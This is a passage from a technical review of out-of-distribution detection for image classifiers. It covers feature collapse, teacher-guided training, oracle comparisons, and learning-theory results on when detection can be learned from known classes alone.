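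For a ResNet-50 trained on colon slides, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 38.2% on handwritten digits, which no person would confuse with the slides. Across the eight foreign datasets, the rate ranged from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures and averaged 53.0%, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the figure for digits alone. For satellite images, the same score detected unseen kinds of land use better (41.3%) than images that did not come from a satellite (49.8%).

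These failures can occur even when the features contain the information that detection needs. For a network trained on slides of kidney tissue, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 76.6% on foreign images, but the Mahalanobis score from the same network had 3.8%. The network had kept enough information to reject almost every foreign image, but the softmax probability did not reflect it.

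The clearest evidence that training on known classes harms detection comes from DINOv2, a vision model trained on a broad collection of images without class labels. The table gives average FPR@95 for nearest-neighbour scores on ten of the datasets. The eleventh, a collection of rock photographs, is an outlier that Yang and colleagues left out of their averages.

| Features | Foreign images | Unseen classes from the same domain |
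|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, as pre-trained | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on known classes | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on known classes | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Pre-trained DINOv2 as a filter, then the fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The first two rows use the same architecture, starting weights and kind of score. Fine-tuning on known classes made foreign images much harder to detect, but it made unseen classes from the same domain easier to detect. A network trained on colon tissue labels evidently learns distinctions that also help with new tissue types, but becomes worse at telling slides from other images.

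The last row shows a practical response, a filter that rejects any image too far from the training images in DINOv2's original features and passes the rest to the ordinary detector. The filter's threshold accepts 99% of training images. It worked badly on the rock photographs because a few odd training pictures, such as one of a marble countertop, raised the threshold. On this dataset, the ResNet-50's FPR@95 on foreign images was still 52.5% with the filter.

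### Features that vary in only a few directions

The same group's next paper gives a different account, in which the information becomes faint instead of disappearing. It starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in deep classifiers. As training continues, the features of each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. The points for C classes span at most C − 1 dimensions. A fully collapsed cat-dog network would therefore place all its training photographs at two points on a line, even if its feature vectors contain 2,048 numbers.

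Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measure how close real networks come to this state by their effective rank:

$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

where λ̂_i is the share of the features' total variance that lies in direction i. If two directions hold half the variance each, the effective rank is 2. If they hold 49% each and two other directions hold 1% each, it is about 2.2. The two weak directions hardly affect the number, although they may contain exactly the difference that a detector needs. A low effective rank is therefore compatible with either lost or faint information.

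To find out which it was, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on eight single-domain datasets, with five different choices of held-out classes for each. In six of the datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of known classes. They split each feature vector into a part in the dominant directions and a remainder. The remainder was larger on average for OOD images than for known ones in 28 of the 30 networks trained on these six datasets, and in all ten networks trained on the other two. So the networks still respond to unfamiliar images in directions they barely use for known ones, which is evidence against complete collapse.

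A detector may still miss this response, as a small example shows. Suppose the features of cats have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. A typical cat differs from the average cat by 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, while an airplane differs by 1 and 0.05. The last column adds 0.01 to both variances. Engineers often add a small constant like this to stabilise variances that are hard to estimate from limited data.

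| Image | Squared ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0001 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Airplane | 1.0025 | 26 | 1.24 |

The ordinary distance, which a nearest-neighbour detector uses, is almost the same for both images. The exact Mahalanobis distance makes the airplane stand out, because 0.05 is five times the usual variation in the second direction. The added constant removes most of this difference.

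Yang and colleagues prove a general version for nearest-neighbour, softmax and energy scores. If known and foreign images look alike in the dominant directions and vary little in the others, their score distributions must be nearly the same. They give a similar argument for the stabilised Mahalanobis score, but don't claim that every possible score would miss the difference. In their kidney-tissue networks, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR@95 of 3.7% on foreign images, compared with 31.5% for the nearest-neighbour score, as expected if much of the difference lay in low-variance directions.

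### A teacher that keeps the faint directions alive

If training neglects some directions because the labels don't need them, another training task might preserve them. Yang and colleagues use a frozen copy of DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image they take the teacher's feature vector and remove the directions that separate the known classes. The student network must then predict what remains, in addition to classifying the image:

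$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos(\hat h(z),\hat u(x))\big]$$

Here 𝓛_CE is the usual cross-entropy, û(x) is the remaining part of the teacher's features, and ĥ(z) is the student's prediction of û(x) from its own features z. The teacher and the prediction layer are needed only during training. The method requires no OOD examples, but the teacher was trained on many kinds of images outside the student's domain.

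The table compares ordinary and teacher-guided ResNet-50s. FPR@95 is for the nearest-neighbour score on foreign images.

| Dataset | Known classes | Effective rank, ordinary | Effective rank, guided | FPR@95, ordinary | FPR@95, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 31.5% | 17.9% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 31.4% | 4.7% |
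| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 18.0 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 117.1 | 62.8% | 50.5% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 33.9% | 28.3% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 389.3 | 60.4% | 40.4% |

Detection improved on all eight datasets, and the average FPR@95 fell from 35.0% to 22.7%. This supports the idea that ordinary training neglects useful directions and that training on a suitable task can preserve them.

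Across the eight datasets, gains in effective rank were only weakly related to gains in detection, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, although Yang and colleagues write that the two grow in proportion. Effective rank rose tenfold in the yoga networks with only a modest gain in detection, and detection improved slightly in the garbage networks even though effective rank fell. The level of collapse also predicts detection poorly. The rock networks had by far the highest effective rank but nearly the worst detection, while the colon networks were among the most collapsed and had the best detection. The rock networks may be a special case, because they were trained on only about 1,250 images and labelled just 67% of test images correctly. But they still show that a network can avoid collapse and be a poor basis for a detector.

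The paper's most prominent result should also be read with some caution. The paper reports that guided training lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR@95 on foreign images from 25.6% to 13.9%, but its results for individual datasets average 22.5% and 15.6%, an improvement of about 7 points instead of nearly 12. Guidance can also hurt logit-based scores. On clothing, it raised the energy score's FPR@95 from 15.8% to 53.7%. It helped the nearest-neighbour score only slightly on unseen classes from the same domain, where the average FPR@95 fell from 70.3% to 68.4%.

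### What an oracle finds in the features

Li and colleagues tested more directly what the features contain by training oracles on both known and unseen images. They used linear oracles, four ImageNet classifiers and three collections of unseen images to divide the error of the Mahalanobis score into parts. The error from "indistinguishable features" is the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1. To estimate the error from "irrelevant features", they computed the main directions of variation in the known and unseen features together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its best result. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. Much of the error in these networks was therefore avoidable in principle, but avoiding it required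 access to the unseen images.

A linear oracle's error is not a lower limit on a detector's error, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible. Suppose one feature is close to 0 for every cat and dog, and equally likely to be −3 or 3 for an airplane. A linear classifier can only rank images by the value of this feature, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A detector trained only on cats and dogs can beat it by using distance from 0, which separates the airplanes perfectly. An oracle can also overstate how much useful information the features contain, because it may separate two datasets by traces of resizing or compression.

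Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a single-author preprint from July 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, uses a diagnostic classifier that is an oracle of the same kind. In most experiments, its input was a "signature" of 77 numbers recording how a model's internal representation changes when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. The AUROC gap between the oracle and the best detector was about 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, an easy far-OOD pair. It was mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 for near OOD, and 0.29 for the posts about Macintosh hardware. A gap of 0.02 hardly matters in practice, so "not detectable" is too strong for many of these settings.

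One result on ordinary features, rather than signatures, suggests the same conclusion. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the oracle separated CIFAR-10 images from known ones with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores reached only 0.635. This benchmark pair was free of the contamination that Balachandran found elsewhere.

An earlier version of the preprint reported that the gap grows as unseen data gets closer to the known data, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance. Balachandran has retracted this claim. The distance measure was based on how well a detector performed, which produced part of the correlation. With an independent measure, the correlation fell to −0.035.

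### The right direction depends on the unknown

Suppose the unseen features have the same spread as the known ones but a different mean. Balachandran proves that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC then depends on how far the mean has moved, measured in units of the known spread, and not on the direction. A detector can't find what the oracle finds because it has to weight all directions equally, while the oracle can use only the one that separates known from unseen features.

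When a detector isn't given the direction that separates an unknown class from the known ones, detection gets harder as the number of directions grows. Suppose known features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the features of airplanes are shifted by three standard deviations in one direction. A detector given this direction has an AUROC of 0.98, however many other directions there are.

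| Number of feature directions | AUROC of the oracle | AUROC of distance from the known mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In the lower rows, random variation in the other directions hides the airplane's difference in the total distance, although the difference itself is no smaller. More photographs of pets would not help, because the calculation already gives the detector the exact distribution of known features.

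The table also suggests that neural collapse can either help or hurt detection, depending on which directions it removes. If compression removes 990 irrelevant directions out of 1,000 and keeps the one in which known and unknown classes differ, the AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.86. If it removes the relevant direction too, the AUROC falls to 0.5. Litian Liu and Yao Qin designed their detector, NCI, for the favourable case. It measures how well an image's features line up with the weights of the predicted class, which is useful when the features of known classes cluster tightly and those of unseen classes fall elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' single-domain tests, though, its average FPR@95 on foreign images was 44.8%, worse than the nearest-neighbour score's 35.0%. Collapse may be more useful to a detector when the known classes are varied enough to keep many different features in use.

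Choosing directions in advance to detect one kind of unseen image can make other kinds harder to detect. Li and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, selecting the 32 main directions from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD together. This improved the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet-OOD but made it significantly worse on Textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals. Similarly, keeping only the wings feature makes airplanes easier to find but discards the information that a car has wheels.

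Variance doesn't offer a reliable rule either, because whether a detector should amplify or ignore low-variance directions depends on the unseen images. The calculation with the faint direction supports giving extra weight to directions in which known images hardly vary. But in four of Balachandran's settings, between 86% and 94% of the difference between known and unseen signatures lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance. Between 9% and 27% of the Mahalanobis score's separation came from directions with almost no variance, which contained at most 0.5% of the difference. Weighting directions more equally improved detection in most of the settings tested, as it did when Li and colleagues simplified the covariance of ImageNet features.

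### Larger models

Larger models trained on more varied images learn more features, so they should lose less of what a detector needs. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, a hard near-OOD test, the linear oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest model. The error from indistinguishable features fell with scale, but "at an extremely slow rate". The best of six ordinary scores performed worse than the oracle at every size, and using the unseen images to choose directions closed much of the gap. Scale therefore reduced the loss of information but didn't solve the problem of finding the right direction. The 2025 measurements don't cover later vision models, and a more flexible oracle might have found less error.

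An internet-scale model has probably learned from many pictures of airplanes, even if a later cat-dog classifier has no label for them. Its success with airplanes therefore does not show that training on known classes alone preserves the information detection needs. Yang and colleagues tried to address this by testing DINOv2 on chest X-rays, which they regard as unfamiliar to it. The pre-trained features separated the X-rays from colon slides with an FPR@95 of 0.1%, so the advantage of pre-training seems to extend beyond the kinds of image in the pre-training data.

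The benefit does not extend to every unseen class. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper, with colon slides as the known data, catching 95% of unseen tissue types using the Mahalanobis score on frozen DINOv2 features meant rejecting every known slide. That paper used the small version of DINOv2, so a larger one might do better. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit. As training on the known classes continued, the effective rank of the features fell and errors on foreign images tended to rise, even when the network started from DINOv2.

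### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish lost, faint and hard-to-find information by testing the same network in several ways. It would start with the DINOv2 comparison, in which fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 on foreign images from 0.9% to 25.4%. Researchers would save the network before, during and after fine-tuning. On each version they would train a flexible, non-linear oracle to separate known images from a particular unseen class, and test it on new images of both. They would then repeat the test after adding slight noise to the features, and compare it with a Mahalanobis score whose variances come from a very large number of known images. The three explanations predict different results for the fine-tuned network:

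| Test on the last layer's features | Information lost | Information faint | Direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible oracle | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Flexible oracle, after slight noise | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Mahalanobis score with accurate variances | fails | succeeds | weak |

An oracle's failure is persuasive evidence that fine-tuning discarded the information only if the oracle had plenty of examples and the same kind of oracle succeeds on the network before fine-tuning. Known and unseen images should also come from the same cameras and go through the same processing, so that the oracle cannot succeed by recognising the source of a file.

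Training might discard the information needed to detect some unseen classes but keep it for others in the same network. Fine-tuning on cats and dogs, for example, might preserve a little information about an airplane's wings but remove everything that distinguishes a wolf from a dog. The experiment would therefore need unseen classes with varying similarity to the known ones.

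## Under what assumptions can detection be learned from known classes alone?

Even if a network's features preserve everything in a photograph, the known classes do not determine which details mark an unknown object. A detector therefore needs some assumption about the unknown, and learning theory can specify precisely which assumptions are enough. Its theorems cover every procedure whose only data come from the known classes, including density models and ensembles, whereas the equal-loss argument covered only classifiers trained on labels. The theorems do not cover a network pre-trained on internet photographs, because its training data include more than cats and dogs.

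### What it means to learn detection

As before, p is the distribution of known inputs, q that of unseen ones and π the share of unseen inputs in use. A detection rule h accepts or rejects each input, and its error is

$$R(h)=(1-\pi)\,P_{x\sim p}\big(h\text{ rejects }x\big)+\pi\,P_{x\sim q}\big(h\text{ accepts }x\big)$$

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a journal version of their 2022 conference paper, consider a whole family of pairs (p, q). One pair might be pets and airplanes, another pets and ships. A learning algorithm A receives n labelled examples S from p, none from q, and outputs a rule. In plain words, detection is learnable if, with enough known examples, some algorithm gets close to the best possible rule for every pair in the family. Leaving aside mistakes between cats and dogs, which Fang and colleagues also count, the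 condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p^n}\Big[R(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R(h)\Big]\le\varepsilon(n)\quad\text{for every pair }(p,q)$$

where 𝓗 is the set of permitted rules and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Detection is difficult to learn because the algorithm must succeed for every pair in the family. If the family contained only the pair of pets and airplanes, and the two never looked alike, an algorithm could ignore its training data and output a handwritten rule for airplanes. A proof that detection is not learnable therefore means that no algorithm succeeds across the whole family, though some detectors may still work on airplanes.

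### When known and unseen inputs overlap

Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 2 for known inputs and between 1 and 3 for unseen ones. Half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where the measurement does not distinguish them. The best way to classify inputs in this range depends on how common unseen inputs are.

| Rule between 1 and 2 | Error if 10% of inputs are unseen | Error if 90% are unseen |
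|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 5% | 45% |
| Reject everything | 45% | 5% |
| Reject a random half | 25% | 25% |

The training data are the same in both columns, so the algorithm must use the same rule for both. The two errors in every row average 25%, while the best possible error in each column is 5%, so the algorithm's error is at least 20 points above the best possible in at least one column, even with unlimited known data. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes detection unlearnable in this way whenever some permitted rule makes no errors on known inputs, another makes none on unseen inputs, and the share π is unknown.

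AUROC does not depend on π, but overlap can also make it impossible to learn the ranking with the best AUROC from known classes alone. Suppose half the known photographs show huskies and half show poodles. If the unseen animals are wolves that look exactly like the huskies, the best ranking rates poodles as more likely to be known than huskies, and has an AUROC of 0.75. If the unseen animals are lambs that look exactly like the poodles, that ranking has an AUROC of 0.25 and the reverse ranking is best. The dog photographs contain no information about which animals will appear, so a classifier can't learn from them which ranking to use.

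*GradPCA* (2025) shows that for any fixed detector and any known distribution, there is an unseen distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. For example, the unseen inputs could all come from the region that the detector accepts, so it would flag none of them.

### Four hundred pictures

Removing the overlap between known and unknown classes is not enough to make detection learnable. For example, a world might contain only 400 possible pictures, a random half of them known and the other half unknown, with pictures within each half equally common. A detector that accepted exactly the 200 known pictures would be perfect. But the algorithm is trained on only 100 examples, all known, and has to classify the remaining pictures.

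At best, the 100 training examples are all different, which leaves 300 pictures that are not among them. Of these, 100 are known and 200 are unknown, and because the division was random, the algorithm cannot tell them apart. If it rejects all 300, it wrongly rejects half the known pictures. When known and unknown inputs are equally common in use, its error is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it accepts all 300, it wrongly accepts every unknown picture, and its error is 0.5. Any mixture of the two gives an error in between.

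The expected error is therefore at least 0.25 for every algorithm. The bound is actually about 0.30, because 100 random draws from 200 pictures include repeats and cover only about 79 pictures on average. Labels of "cat" and "dog" on the training examples would not help, because they carry no information about the other pictures.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Konstantin Garov and Kamalika Chaudhuri, turns this reasoning into a general theorem. The proof takes 3N inputs, makes a random 2N of them known and gives the algorithm N examples. Some division then leaves it with an expected error of at least

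$$\min\left\{\pi,\ \tfrac{1-\pi}{2}\right\}$$

If the family of pairs can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, no single number of examples is enough for every pair.

Real photographs are not divided at random, since pictures that resemble a cat usually show cats, and a detector can exploit this regularity. The example shows only that the known data alone do not provide such regularities.

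### One unknown picture

In ordinary classification, the usual remedy is to restrict the permitted rules. If their VC dimension is finite, meaning that they can divide only a limited number of inputs in every possible way, a good rule can be found from enough labelled examples of both classes. Fang and colleagues prove that this remedy can fail for detection even when known and unseen inputs never overlap.

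Limiting a classifier to very simple rules does not guarantee that it can learn detection from known classes alone. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, of which 999 are known and one is unseen, and the only rules allowed have the form "accept everything except this picture". These rules have a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for a set with more than one rule. After 100 known examples, at least 900 pictures remain, any of which could be the unseen one. If half the inputs in use are the unseen picture, rejecting all the remaining pictures gives an error of about 45%, and accepting them all gives 50%. A single example of the unseen picture would be enough to identify the correct rule.

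If only 1,000 pictures were possible, a large enough training set would contain nearly all the known ones. No training set can cover the known inputs this way if they vary continuously. Suppose that in one case, known measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second case, an interval one millionth wide is missing from the known measurements, and every unseen input has the same value, which lies inside that interval. In the first case, 1,000 examples have a 99.9% chance of all missing that interval, so the two cases produce nearly identical training data. An algorithm that accepts almost everything between 0 and 1, as it should in the first case, will usually accept the unseen value in the second. Collecting more examples doesn't remove the problem, because the interval could be even narrower.

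Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every algorithm has an expected error of at least π(1 − π) for some such pair, which is 25% when known and unseen inputs are equally common. They use the construction to refute the claim, which they describe as a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper, that a finite VC dimension is enough if the permitted rules include a good one for every pair.

For rules based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. A guarantee that holds once the training set covers most of these images is of no practical use.

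They also distinguish between not knowing p, the distribution of the known classes, and not knowing q, the distribution of the unknown ones. If there are only finitely many possibilities for p, an algorithm can soon tell from the training data which one is present. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single rule is nearly the best for every q that might accompany that p. If no such rule exists, more photographs of pets will help an algorithm learn what pets look like but won't make detection learnable.

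### Accepting only what lies near a known example

The hidden value in the last example is contrived, and several assumptions exclude it. The simplest is that a gap of more than some distance τ separates every unseen input from every known input that could occur, and that the engineer knows τ. The algorithm can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of some training example.

For instance, suppose known measurements range from 1.0 to 2.6 and τ is 0.5. With training examples at 1.0, 1.4 and 2.6, the detector accepts everything from 0.5 to 1.9 and from 2.1 to 3.1. Unseen inputs lie below 0.5 or above 3.1, so the detector never accepts them. It wrongly rejects a known input at 2.0, but a training example at 1.9 would correct that. If the engineer had overestimated the gap and unseen inputs could occur at 2.9, the detector would accept them however many training examples it had.

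This is a nearest-neighbour detector that uses only the closest example. Fang and colleagues note that the score of Sun, Ming and colleagues, which uses the k-th nearest example, also succeeds in the limit if there is a gap, the region of possible inputs is bounded and the known classes are learnable. However, the threshold is usually chosen to accept 95% of held-out pets, which doesn't take into account the unseen objects that τ also depends on.

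Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the family. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always reaches a good rule eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution. If a gap is the only assumption, known inputs might form ten separate clusters or ten million, so no fixed number of examples is enough. The algorithm can still determine when to stop, because the gap guarantees that it accepts no unseen inputs. It only has to check how many new known inputs it rejects, which requires only known data.

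The gap case becomes uniformly learnable if the size of the known region is limited. The proof divides the region into small cubes and requires enough examples to reach every cube that contains much of the probability. The table applies the resulting bound to a region ten times as wide as the gap, for a detector that should, with 95% confidence, reject at most 5% of known inputs.

| Dimensions | Number of examples that is enough |
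|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 155,000 |
| 3 | 11 million |
| 10 | 9 × 10²⁰ |

The bound is loose, but in the worst case the number of examples needed still grows rapidly with dimension. A ten-dimensional ball of this width can hold at least 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) points that are all more than τ apart. By the argument with 3N inputs, any algorithm given a third as many examples as there are points has an expected error of at least 25% for some division of these points.

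Nearest-neighbour detectors still work on some image datasets with tens of thousands of training images and 512 features, so their features must be far more concentrated than in the worst case. This is consistent with the low effective ranks that Yang, Kar and colleagues measured, although the same concentration can also cause a detector to miss an unseen class.

### Smooth densities and convex regions

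A gap rules out near OOD inputs that lie right beside known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's other assumptions allow such inputs but restrict the distributions in other ways.

One is that the density of known inputs changes gradually. Formally, the density f is Hölder continuous if

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$$

for known constants C and γ. If known and unseen inputs do not overlap, f is zero wherever unseen inputs occur, so it must already be low nearby. Suppose f rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. A detector that accepts only where f is at least 0.1 keeps a distance of 0.1 from every unseen input and loses just 1% of known ones. If the known inputs were instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, the density would drop from 0.5 to nothing at the edge, and unseen inputs could sit immediately beyond it.

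This partly justifies rejecting low-density inputs, a method that failed badly on house numbers. But the detector needs an accurate density estimate, which is hard to obtain for images, and the constants depend on the coordinates.

Alternatively, we can assume that the density of unseen inputs is smooth. Because this density is zero at every known input, it must be low nearby, so small enough regions around the training examples will contain very few unseen inputs.

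A different kind of assumption is convexity, which requires every point on a straight line between two known inputs to be a possible known input. The algorithm can then accept the convex hull of its training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them, without accepting any unknown input. In two or more dimensions, this method also requires the known inputs to have a continuous distribution. If nearly all known inputs lay exactly on a circle, with only a few inside, the hull of any finite set of examples would miss almost all known inputs.

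| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Good rule eventually? | Fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known gap | yes | if the known region has a known maximum size |
| Smooth density, known or unseen inputs | yes | if the known region has a known maximum size |
| Convex known region | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
| Convex known region and continuous distribution | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

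Convexity is implausible for photographs, because averaging two cat pictures pixel by pixel gives a double exposure rather than a picture of another cat. In a network's features, convexity is more plausible for each class separately than for all classes together. If cats and dogs form separate clusters, an unseen kind of animal might fall between them, inside the convex hull of the combined training data.

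### The space in which the airplane is far away

A gap that exists in one representation may be useless or absent in another. For example, a strip of four pixels showing a cat's striped fur might have the values 0, 1, 0, 1. If the cat moves by one pixel, the strip becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a distance of 2 from the original. A plain grey strip, with 0.5 in every pixel, is only 1 away. A detector with a radius large enough to accept the moved fur would therefore also accept the grey strip. A detector with a smaller radius would need training examples of the cat in every possible position.

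Features can help by ignoring position, but they can also ignore what distinguishes an unknown class from a known one. In the three-feature example, a network that loses the wings feature gives the pointed airplane the same features as the cat. The photographs may still differ in thousands of pixels, but the two distributions overlap for a detector that uses only the features, so the impossibility results for overlap apply to it. Li and colleagues found that dogs and cats overlapped in a three-class network, which suggests how this can happen in practice.

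The assumption therefore has to hold in the space where the detector works. For a classifier-based detector, training on known classes shapes that space, and a gap between pets and airplanes does not lower the training loss. The equal-loss argument therefore applies again, even if a gap between the original photographs makes detection learnable in principle.

The positive theorems give limited support to existing detectors. Fang and colleagues present some of their results as theoretical support for the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. The theorems show that, under the stated assumptions, some algorithm can find a network whose score separates known from unseen inputs. They do not establish that ordinary cross-entropy training is such an algorithm.

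Choosing a representation means assuming something about the unknown, because irrelevant features make a relevant difference harder to detect. *No Free Lunch* (2023) concludes that no detector can catch every kind of anomaly. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the example of finding birds with unusually long beaks. In a simplified Gaussian model, the difference between the true and false positive rates falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes, so quadrupling the number of attributes halves it. The best representation would include beak length and little else, but choosing it requires knowing that beak length matters.

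### Unusual compared with what?

Statisticians addressed this need for assumptions before deep learning. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, hold that some prior assumption about anomalies is unavoidable when there are no labelled examples of them. They express it through a reference distribution μ and a threshold ρ. If h(x) is the density of the data relative to μ, an input is anomalous when

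$$h(x)=\frac{dP}{d\mu}(x)\le\rho$$

where P is the distribution that produced the data. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a pet collection are dark. If 10% of reference photographs are dark, the ratio is 0.1. If only 0.1% are, it is 10. With ρ = 1, dark photographs are anomalies under the first reference and ordinary under the second, although the pet collection is the same.

Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that the reference μ is uniform. A uniform reference may no longer be uniform after a change of coordinates, which explains Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density models.

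Steinwart and colleagues also prove that finding anomalies in this sense is equivalent to a classification problem. One labels the data 1, draws artificial examples from μ and labels them −1. If the data have a weight of s = 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial examples the rest, then

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x)+1-s}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) exceeds ρ. With ρ = 1, the dark photographs get 9% under the first reference and 91% under the second. The discriminator of Bitterwolf and colleagues has the same form, but uses collected outliers instead of artificial examples. Both kinds of example are available, so an engineer can measure how well a classifier solves this problem. The result measures how well the detector finds inputs that are rare relative to μ, and those inputs are not necessarily airplanes.

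*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses different assumptions about the unseen distribution to derive different ways of transforming a network's features.

### Later theory with a reference sample

Leslie Valiant discussed learning from one class alone in 1984, using the example of telling elephants from non-elephants (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*). It is reasonable to speak of the distribution of elephants, but less clear what the distribution of everything else would be. Work from 1987 onwards showed that hardly any interesting set of rules can be learned from positive examples alone, and even rules that divide a plane with a straight line cannot.

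The example with one unknown picture also applies to rules that separate known from unknown with a straight line. If the 1,000 pictures are arranged around a circle, a line can cut off any one of them from the others. These rules therefore include "accept everything except this picture", and 100 known examples again leave an error of at least about 45%.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis show that a reference sample changes this completely. Let D* be the distribution of all inputs in use, known and unseen together, and let D be a distribution from which the algorithm can draw unlabelled examples. In the simplest version, they assume that for every set of inputs B

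$$D^*(B)\le\frac{1}{\sigma}\,D(B)$$

for a known σ between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.5, anything that makes up 1% of the inputs in use must make up at least 0.5% of the reference. The reference may also contain any amount of irrelevant material that this leaves room for. Under this assumption, every set of rules with a finite VC dimension is learnable. The number of examples grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by (εσ)², where ε is the permitted error. For straight lines in a plane, whose VC dimension is 3, an error of 5% with σ = 0.5 needs on the order of 4,800 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

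The algorithm is pessimistic. Among the rules that accept nearly all the known examples, it chooses the one that accepts the fewest reference examples. Suppose the unknown picture makes up a quarter of the reference and the other 999 pictures share the rest equally. A line that cuts off the unknown picture removes far more of the reference than any line elsewhere on the circle. It also cuts off neighbouring pictures that the training set missed, about 19 on average. The resulting error is about 1% instead of 45%. In general, one such step is not enough, so the algorithm repeats it on the regions where earlier steps may have failed and accepts only what every chosen rule accepts.

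*Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) uses this approach to learn unions of intervals, again with a reference distribution. These results do not show that detection can be learned from known classes alone, because if airplanes occur in use, the condition requires the reference to contain them too, though they need no labels. The assumption is weaker than the one behind the guarantee from unlabelled uploads, because the reference need not match the inputs that the detector will receive.

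### Testing the assumptions on real data

Garov and Chaudhuri regard separation between known and unseen data as common in practice and give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example, but they do not measure the separation. The example is surprising because ImageNet-O was built from images that a standard network confidently mistook for ImageNet classes. A clear gap is therefore doubtful, at least in such a network's features.

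A direct test would fix the features and measure the distances from the training images to new images of known classes and to images of unseen classes. For the gap theorem to be useful, nearly all the known distances must be smaller than all the unseen ones. One close pair, such as an unseen wolf and a training husky, can refute a proposed gap, but no finite sample can confirm it because the next unseen image may be closer. Researchers should therefore report whether the smallest unseen distance keeps falling as they add unseen images.

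The number of training images matters too. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about 2ᵈ times as many images, which is eight times as many in 3 dimensions and about a billion times as many in 30. Researchers could estimate how many dimensions the features actually occupy by adding images of the known classes and recording how quickly the distances shrink. They could then judge whether a realistic training set could cover those classes.

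Convexity is easy to refute, since a computer can check whether features of images from an unseen class lie inside the convex hull of the known ones. Finding none inside would only weakly support the assumption, because in hundreds of dimensions the hull of a realistic training set also excludes most new images from known classes. Smoothness is harder to test, because detecting a narrow dip in the density, where an unseen class might lie, requires many known images around it.

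Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that worst-case theorems may be too pessimistic about practice, since nobody chooses the airplanes to defeat a particular detector. An average-case theory could give better guarantees, but it would need a distribution over the unseen classes likely to appear in use. Researchers could approximate this distribution by holding out many classes, choosing τ with some of them and testing it on the others. The result would apply to airplanes only if airplanes relate to the known classes in much the same way as the held-out classes do.
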